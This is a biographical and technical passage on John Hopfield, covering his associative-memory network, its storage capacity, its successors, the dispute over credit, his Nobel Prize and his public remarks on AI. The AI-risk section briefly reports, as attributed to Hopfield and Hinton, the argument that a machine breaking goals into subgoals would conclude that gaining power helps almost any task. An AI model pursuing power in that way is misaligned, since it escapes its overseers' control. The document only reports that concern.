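The energy argument guarantees that the network settles, but not that it settles on a stored pattern. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units with random patterns to see whether they settled on the stored ones.

With 100 units and 5 patterns, almost every pattern was stable. With 10 patterns, his approximate theory predicted that about 40% would survive without error, and in the simulations 60% did. With 15, about half of the patterns moved to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest moved to quite different states. He estimated that a network of N units could hold about 0.15N patterns before recall errors became severe.

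He tested recall in a network of 30 units holding 5 patterns. When the starting state differed from the nearest pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern more than 90% of the time. When it differed in 12 units, the network did so only 20% of the time. About 85% of runs from random starting states ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, which later researchers call spurious memories.

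Hopfield then altered the model to see what would make it fail. Keeping only the sign of each connection reduced the number of patterns it could store by about a third. Removing one direction of every connection destroyed the symmetry that the energy argument needs and raised the error rate, but the network still had stable states. Even 30 units with entirely random connections usually settled, though some runs alternated between two states or wandered within a small region of possible states. He had less success making one memory lead to the next. He could not produce sequences longer than four states, and the network did not follow even those faithfully.

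Hopfield considered this robustness central. Sound travels through any material whatever the exact forces between its atoms, and he hoped that memory would be similarly insensitive to the details of neurons. The simulations support this for the changes he tried. Unlike the transfer RNA experiments, which could have shown that a real enzyme did not use the proposed scheme, the simulations could only show what follows from the model's assumptions.

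### Storage capacity

Interference between stored patterns limits the network's capacity. When the network is in one stored pattern, the rule gives each unit an input that favours its correct state, but the other patterns add a random contribution. Kleinfeld shows that if the correct input has size 1, the random part has a variance of P/N, where P is the number of patterns. As P grows, the random part more often outweighs the correct input and flips units out of their correct state.

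In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods from spin-glass theory to calculate how many patterns a very large network of N units can store. They found a sharp transition at about 0.138N patterns, often rounded to 0.14N. The network settles close to the stored patterns, with a few errors, until their number passes this threshold, when recall of all of them fails at once. Nearly perfect recall requires far fewer patterns. Kleinfeld's formula for recalling a single memory with at most one wrong unit, P/N < 0.25/ln N, limits a network of 1,000 units to about 36 patterns, compared with 138 at the transition.

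The agreement between 0.15 and 0.138 is partly a coincidence. Hopfield's figure came from simulations of at most a hundred units with states of 0 and 1, and he noted that the ±1 version can store twice as much at the same accuracy. The later calculation used ±1 units and a different criterion for failure. It still confirmed his main finding, that capacity grows in proportion to the number of units, without relying on such small simulations.

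### Continuous units and the travelling salesman

Neurobiologists and circuit engineers doubted that real neurons or circuits would behave like the model, because neither jumps instantly between two values. In *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, Hopfield (1984) replaced the two states with a smooth S-shaped response and included the time a cell takes to charge up. He found an energy function for this network that also never rises, provided the connections are symmetric. When the response curve is steep, the stable states correspond one to one with those of the original network, but some disappear when the curve is gentler. He was certain that a circuit of amplifiers and resistors built this way would work as a memory, but he was unsure whether the new units were close enough to real neurons.

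Because the network automatically lowers its energy, it could be used for more than memory. One can design the energy function so that low values correspond to good solutions of another problem, then let the network search for one. In *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (1985), Hopfield and David Tank tried this on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city once. For ten cities they used 100 units, one for each combination of a city and a place in the order. The energy combined the length of the route with penalties for breaking the rules, such as visiting a city twice. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips. In 20 simulated runs, the network found a valid route 16 times, and about half the runs gave one of the two shortest.

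Wilson and Pawley could not reproduce this success. In *On the Stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem Algorithm of Hopfield and Tank* (1988), they reported valid routes in only about 15% of their runs on ten-city problems. The other runs froze in invalid states or failed to settle in the time allowed. These failures do not contradict the energy argument, which guarantees only that the network will reach a state from which its energy cannot go lower. That state may be a poor route or no route at all. The result also depends on how the designer balances the penalties against the route length. The circuit was unreliable for planning routes. Its more lasting contribution was the idea that a network could compute by settling, which Bialek credits with opening a more general way to think about neural circuits.

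### Predecessors and the dispute over credit

Hopfield took most of the parts of his model from others, and his 1982 paper cites many of them. The two-state neuron came from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. The storage rule came from earlier work on associative networks, including a talk by the physicist Leon Cooper at a 1973 Nobel symposium, where Hopfield spoke about hemoglobin. In 1974 William Little had compared networks of on/off neurons to systems of magnetic spins. Little's neurons all updated at the same time, and Hopfield explained why he thought real neurons could not.

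The hardest case is Shun-ichi Amari, whose *Learning Patterns and Pattern Sequences by Self-Organizing Nets of Threshold Elements* (1972) described a network that learns patterns and recalls them as stable states. Hopfield cited papers by Amari from 1977 and 1978, but not this one. After the Nobel Prize, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism* (2024) that the Hopfield network was Amari's and that the prize committee had failed to credit him.

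Schmidhuber has a good case that Amari came first. Amari's 1972 network stored patterns in its connections and recalled them from damaged copies, ten years before Hopfield's paper. Kleinfeld, who admires Hopfield, also names Amari's work as a precedent. Hopfield's paper does not cite Amari's, but this does not show whether Hopfield knew of it.

But Hopfield added a way to describe the network's behaviour as movement downhill on an energy surface, which he could do because he restricted himself to symmetric connections and updated units one at a time. Bialek calls this making progress "by taking a step backward", since the restrictions made the model less general. The restrictions also let physicists apply what they had recently learned about spin glasses, and within three years they had calculated the network's capacity. Hopfield therefore has a stronger claim to credit for the energy picture,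 and for the research it made possible, than for the network itself.

### From the Boltzmann machine to language models

Geoffrey Hinton and Sejnowski built directly on Hopfield's energy function in their Boltzmann machine, reported in 1983. Its units sometimes change in a way that raises the energy. Once the network has run long enough, the probability of finding it in a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), where T sets the amount of noise. They also added hidden units, which do not directly represent any part of the data and let the network capture more complicated regularities.

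The machine learns by comparing two conditions. In the first, the visible units are held at values from the data, and in the second, the whole network runs freely. The connection between two units grows stronger if they are active together more often in the first condition than in the second, and weaker if they are active together less often. Over many repetitions, the network becomes more likely to produce states like the data. Hopfield's storage rule sets the connections directly from the patterns, and his network has no hidden units to train.

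This learning method was too slow for most practical uses. A simplified version helped researchers train networks with many layers in the 2000s, but faster computers soon made it unnecessary. According to Physics Today, language models use backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and uses calculus to work out how each connection should change to reduce it. Signals in these networks flow from input to output rather than circulating until they settle. Bialek says that large language models are "very far from the Hopfield model or the Boltzmann machine". He thinks they might have come about without either, although the research that led to them included both.

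### Dense associative memory

Hopfield returned to the problem of capacity in 2016 with Dmitry Krotov. Their starting point was another way to write the original energy. Let m be the overlap between the network's state and a stored pattern, meaning the number of units that agree minus the number that disagree. Apart from a constant, the energy is −½ Σ m², summed over the patterns. Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a function that grows faster:

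E = −Σ F(m).

A faster-growing function gives the nearest pattern more weight. In a network of 100 units, a perfectly matching pattern has an overlap of 100, and an unrelated one typically has an overlap of about ±10. Squaring the overlaps makes the matching pattern contribute about 100 times as much as an unrelated one. Raising them to the fourth power makes it contribute about 10,000 times as much, so it takes many more unrelated patterns to outweigh it. According to Bialek, capacity grows as Nⁿ⁻¹ when F(m) = mⁿ, and exponentially with N when F is exponential. The disadvantage is that the energy no longer depends only on pairs of units. Krotov and Hopfield later argued that a network with pairwise connections could produce the same energy if it had additional hidden units.

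The exponential version led to an unexpected connection with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer uses an operation called attention to decide which parts of a text matter for the next step. It compares a list of numbers, the query, with many others, the keys, and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. It then uses the weights to average a third set of lists, the values. In *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a dense associative memory with continuous states updates itself in the same way:

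new state = Σ wᵤξᵤ, with wᵤ = exp(βξᵤ·s) / Σᵥ exp(βξᵥ·s).

Here s is the current state, the ξᵤ are the stored patterns, and β controls how strongly the closest pattern dominates. The state serves as the query, and the patterns serve as both keys and values. Despite this mathematical match, engineers introduced the transformer in 2017 without deriving it from Hopfield's work, and they train its connections by backpropagation.

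### A memory made of atoms and light

In the original model, storing too many patterns turns the network into a spin glass full of unwanted stable states. Marsh, Schuller and colleagues (2025) used such states as memories in *High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass*. Lev Lab, the Stanford laboratory that ran the experiment, announced the paper's publication in *Science* in *New Science paper!* (2026).

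The group trapped up to 20 clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms between two mirrors, and studied networks of up to 16 clouds in detail. Each cloud contains about 40,000 atoms and can form one of two patterns, which act as the two states of a spin. Light bouncing between the mirrors connects every cloud to every other. To find the memories, the group started each network from up to 400 random states and recorded where it settled. They then checked which of those final states the network could recover at least half the time after an error in one spin.

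Networks of 16 spins had an average of 11.9 such memories, compared with 3.6 for simulated Hopfield networks of the same size. Loosening the traps raised the count in one network from 14 to 25, about seven times the Hopfield figure. The light pushes loosely held clouds out of position, changing their connections in a way that reinforces the memory the network is approaching. The group also thinks the spins tend to flip in whichever way lowers the energy most, which would make recall more dependable than random downhill steps would. The counts match simulations of that behaviour, but the group has not yet observed the spins closely enough to confirm it.

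The comparison with Hopfield's limit needs care because his rule stores patterns that the user selects, whereas the experimenters found the patterns that each network happened to have. The memories in the network they studied most closely also tolerated errors in fewer spins, an average of 2.1 compared with 3.9 for the Hopfield model. Marsh and colleagues have therefore shown that a spin glass can recall patterns reliably, but they have not yet shown that a user can store arbitrary information in it.

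### What remains open about brains

Hopfield's simulations could not settle whether real networks of neurons behave like his model. Connections between real neurons are not generally symmetric, and the brain contains many types of neuron with different rules for connecting and firing. Kleinfeld notes that symmetric connections occur more often than chance would predict and that attractors can survive when the symmetry is weak. That makes the model more plausible but does not show that brains store memories as Hopfield proposed.

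The best experimental support is for a descendant of the model. In 1995 Sompolinsky and colleagues extended it from separate stable states to a continuous ring of them, which could represent a direction. Two decades later, Vivek Jayaraman and Johannes Seelig found activity in the fly brain that tracks the animal's heading as such a ring would, and Bialek adds that the neurons are physically wired as a ring. These findings are good evidence that some brains compute with attractors. But heading is a single quantity, and critics cited by Kleinfeld object that the theory has only matched behaviours and circuits this simple. The 1982 model was meant to explain how many unrelated memories are stored, which is much harder to test.

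## Honours, the Nobel Prize and his statements on AI

### Honours before the Nobel Prize

The American Physical Society (APS) gave Hopfield his first major prize, the Oliver E. Buckley Prize, in 1969 for work on light in crystals. He shared it with David Thomas. Princeton University says the prize was for research into light-emitting diodes, while Bialek links it to Hopfield and Thomas's 1963 paper on spatial dispersion. These descriptions overlap because a light-emitting diode is a semiconductor crystal that turns electrical energy into light. The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering's *Professor John Hopfield* dates the Buckley Prize to 1968, but a photograph Hopfield showed in his Nobel lecture supports 1969. It shows Thomas receiving his half from Luis Alvarez, who was the society's president that year.

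The next awards are harder to tie to a single piece of work. His 1983 MacArthur Fellowship paid for five years of research, but such grants are not awarded for a particular result. In 1985 the APS gave him its Max Delbrück Prize in Biological Physics. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics awarded him the Dirac Medal in 2001 for "important contributions in an impressively broad spectra of scientific subjects". The Franklin Institute gave him its medal in 2019 for applying theoretical physics to biological questions, including neuroscience and genetics. In 2022 he shared the Boltzmann Medal, the main international award in statistical physics, with the Indian physicist Deepak Dhar. Statistical physics explains the behaviour of large systems from the interactions of their parts, so it covers both the spin glass and the Hopfield network.

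He was also president of the APS, in 2006 according to the American Institute of Physics and the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Princeton University writes that he became vice president in 2004 and president a year later, but the society's officers spend a year as president-elect between those two posts, so a vice president of 2004 would become president in 2006.

Hopfield had also advised the government. In the 1960s he belonged to a NASA study group that modelled the moon's surface, and from 1971 to 1973 he sat on the Strategic Military Panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee.

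### The Nobel Prize

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning ...". Hopfield and his wife were staying in a cottage in Hampshire, England, and returned from getting flu jabs and coffee to find a large number of emails. Bialek notes that the physics prize had never before been awarded for work in biological physics.

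In 2025 Hopfield shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Bill Dally and Jensen Huang for contributions to modern machine learning. Only the last two of these honours are explicitly for machine learning, which Hopfield did not set out to build.

He gave his Nobel lecture, titled "Physics is a point of view", in Stockholm on 8 December 2024. The title was also a reply to people who had spent two months arguing that the prize was not for physics. He spoke largely about how he had chosen his problems, which he considered the main factor in what a scientist achieves. He quoted the chemist Linus Pauling, who used to ask himself whether he was likely to be able to contribute to a problem.

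### The dispute over whether the work is physics

On the afternoon of the announcement, a Washington Post reporter asked how work that had revolutionised computer science fitted within physics. Hopfield replied, "What defines the field of physics?", and the audience at Princeton applauded at length.

Bialek reports that some professional physicists denounced the physics prize on social media, though he declines to name them. The complaints grew the next day, when the chemistry prize was awarded partly for AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the structures of proteins. Critics claimed that the Nobel committees had fallen for hype about AI, and some suggested ChatGPT for the literature prize.

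Physics Today sets out a more serious version of the objection. If physics is the study of the natural world, today's neural networks fall outside it, because people invented them and they bear little resemblance to biological neurons. Sara Solla of Northwestern University says that backpropagation, the method engineers use to train them, is "a totally unrealistic mechanism in a real brain", and that the engineers' goal is a machine that works. Solla was describing the field, not attacking the prize, but a critic could take her point further. The academy honoured Hopfield and Hinton for enabling a technology that now relies on backpropagation, not on Hopfield's energy function, so the critic could argue that his 1982 paper was a poor reason for a physics prize even if it was good physics.

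The Nobel committee defended the prize by pointing to the ideas' origins in physics. Its chair, Ellen Moons, said that the laureates had used "fundamental concepts from statistical physics" to design their networks (*John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, Physics World, 2024). Mark Pearce, another member, called their work fundamental and based on physical understanding. The committee went further in its scientific background to the prize, writing that artificial neural networks extend the boundaries of physics to include life and computation. This partly concedes the critics' point, because it implies that the work lay outside the existing boundaries.

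Bialek replies that such boundaries have always moved. In the 1960s some biologists doubted that studying DNA was real biology. For decades general relativity was studied mainly in mathematics departments, because it had so little contact with experiment. Even Hopfield's first subject, the study of solids, was not readily accepted, and physicists who looked down on it called it "squalid state physics". Bialek thinks physicists are distinguished by the kind of question they ask and the kind of answer they want. *Emergence of Brains* (2025), a review article in *PRX Life*, similarly treats emergence as one of the main themes of physics, and the 2024 prize as recognition of new classes of emergent phenomena.

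Hopfield defines physics more broadly still, as the point of view he grew up with, in which the atom, the washing machine and his bicycle were only incidentally the subject matter. He told Physics Today that one could take a narrow view or welcome more applied physics, and said, "I'm one of the welcomers".

This definition is so broad that it also covers good engineers and chemists, who take things apart and work out quantitatively how they behave. But the 1982 paper counts as physics without it. The network has the same mathematical form as a spin glass, and physicists used their own methods to find a sharp transition in how much it can store. The preprint server where physicists post their papers has a category called "disordered systems and neural networks". Leo van Hemmen of the Technical University of Munich calls the model "excellent physics by itself", and the evidence supports him.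 The critics have a stronger case about the citation. Hopfield's model did contribute to modern AI, but more through the people and ideas it inspired than through its equations.

### What he has said about AI

In a long 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hopfield was more interested in what AI lacked than in what it might do. He said that most physical systems made of many similar parts have collective properties, such as sound waves in air or the weather. Brains have rhythms that arise in the same way, and evolution could have put them to use. He thought that artificial networks made no use of collective properties.

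He also doubted that feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, understood anything. "Understanding is more than just an enormous lookup table," he said. Such a network could be fairly reliable on questions that resembled its training examples, but nobody could know how it would behave on others. His example was a ball rolling across a street at dusk. A human driver expects a child to run after it, but a network not trained on such a situation would not predict this.

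Hopfield came closest to a forecast when he described how AI advances. He said researchers take the current picture of the brain, do everything they can with it until progress "grinds into the sand", and then need another idea from neurobiology. He guessed that making something like a human might take a couple more of these rounds, but said he did not know.

The lookup-table comparison is less convincing now that AI systems solve mathematical problems nobody had solved before. In the interview, Hopfield had already admitted that one big surprise was how useful learning systems could be when they were so plainly unlike biology.

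Three years later he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter opposed a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", not AI development in general. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reprints it with the institute's list of signatories, which includes Hopfield as "inventor of associative neural networks". ABC News' *Pioneers in artificial intelligence win the Nobel Prize in physics* also reports that he signed early petitions for strong control of the technology.

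A signature is weak evidence of a person's detailed views. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the letter's most apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The contributors were not a random sample, and there is no evidence that Hopfield was among them. His signature therefore shows that he wanted more caution in 2023, but not that he agreed with every proposal in the letter.

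Hopfield made his fullest public remarks on AI at the Princeton press conference on the day of the Nobel announcement, which he joined by video. According to *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024), an AFP report published by CGTN, he said he had watched two powerful and potentially hazardous technologies, biological engineering and nuclear physics, develop during his lifetime. He was used to technologies that could do both good and harm. AI unnerved him because he saw no control over it and did not understand it well enough to know the limits of what people could do with it. He said modern systems seemed to be "absolute marvels", but nobody knew how they worked.

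Hopfield gave two examples from fiction. One was ice-nine, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that its inventor designs to help soldiers cope with mud, but that accidentally freezes the world's oceans. The other, which Niemann, Borenstein and O'Brien report, was the dystopia of George Orwell's *1984*, where the rulers control people on purpose. Most of what Hopfield said that day concerned unintended harm.

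He also compared AI with gene editing a few decades earlier, when he had worked with other scientists to draw up ethical limits for the new technology. He mainly recommended research, saying he would "strongly advocate understanding as an essential need of the field" and that he thought Hinton would too.

Press coverage has tended to merge the two laureates' views. Physics Today, for example, credits both with the argument that a machine able to break its goals into smaller ones would soon work out that gaining power helps with almost any task, whereas AFP attributes the warning about AI taking control to Hinton. Hopfield came closest to that warning when he said he worried about anything faster and bigger than people and asked whether it could live with them peacefully.

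Later that month Hopfield told The Swarthmore Phoenix that machine learning was too narrow for an undergraduate degree, and that students should choose something broader, such as computer science or neuroscience. He said people who want to connect distant subjects need a wide base to start from. In December, Physics Today asked him about the effort to understand how neural networks work. He said that if there were an obvious approach, a horde of people would be trying it, but there was no horde "because nobody knows where to start".

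He returned to the subject in Nobel Prize Conversations' *John Hopfield* (2025), a podcast recorded at his English cottage and released on 9 July. Hopfield and the host, Adam Smith, discussed the future of AI, Hopfield's greatest fears about it, and how chemists and physicists might work together more closely. He described himself there as "a one-man band playing little tunes".

The Future of Life Institute has since organised a stronger statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Hinton at the top and mentions five Nobel laureates, but it does not name Hopfield, so it is not evidence that he signed.

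### Can anyone foresee what a large system will do?

Hopfield based these remarks on an argument from solid-state physics. Town Topics quotes him as saying that large systems have collective properties that one "can't possibly intuit" from the elementary parts. A designer may know some of these properties at the start, but adding more interactions can change them. So nobody can be sure, he said, that "some spontaneous but unwanted thing" is not hidden inside.

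In 2020, while making a different point, he had described a good example of familiar parts causing trouble only when they act together. The engineers of London's Millennium Bridge had considered the back-and-forth push of people's steps but neglected the sideways push. When crowds walked across, the bridge swayed slightly, the sway drew people into step, and their steps made it sway more. The bridge had to close for two years while engineers stiffened it.

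Hopfield's own network is an even simpler case. He chose the rule for every connection himself but still had to run the network to find its spurious memories.

Modern networks are far harder to inspect. Bialek writes that it is nearly impossible to say what a single node does, and suspects this may be unavoidable when a system's functions are emergent.

Even so, such systems could be understood in Hopfield's sense of the word. In the 2020 interview he said that a simulation of every molecule in the atmosphere would reproduce the weather accurately but explain nothing. To understand weather, one needs winds, pressure differences and hurricanes. A property that nobody can guess from the parts may still be easy to measure, and even to predict, once someone finds the right description. This happened with the storage limit of his network, which he estimated from simulations and other physicists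 calculated three years later. AI lacks a similar description of its large-scale behaviour. Bialek asks what exactly has emerged in these systems and how one would measure it, and he does not yet know whether physics can answer.

Unforeseen properties are also not necessarily dangerous. Many emergent properties are harmless, and some, such as the rigidity of a solid, are very useful. Hopfield's argument shows that an unpleasant surprise is possible, but not how likely it is or how bad it would be. People already use computer-written text and fake images to deceive others and influence elections, and Bernhard Mehlig of the University of Gothenburg objects that talk of computers taking over the world makes the public take these dangers less seriously. Understanding how a network works internally would do little to prevent them, because the harm comes from how people choose to use it.

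Hopfield's comparison with nuclear physics raises the same difficulty. He told The Swarthmore Phoenix that people now understand how nuclear weapons work and that the problem has become much more a political one. He argues that understanding AI is necessary for controlling it, and he may be right, but his own example suggests that understanding will not be enough, since it did not make nuclear weapons safe.

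Hopfield proposed little else in these statements, and he gave no date by which AI might become dangerous and no probability of catastrophe. The 2023 letter contained detailed policies, including new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm, but the institute had written them. Hinton was more specific even on the day of the Nobel announcement, when he called for governments to make large companies provide computing power for safety research.
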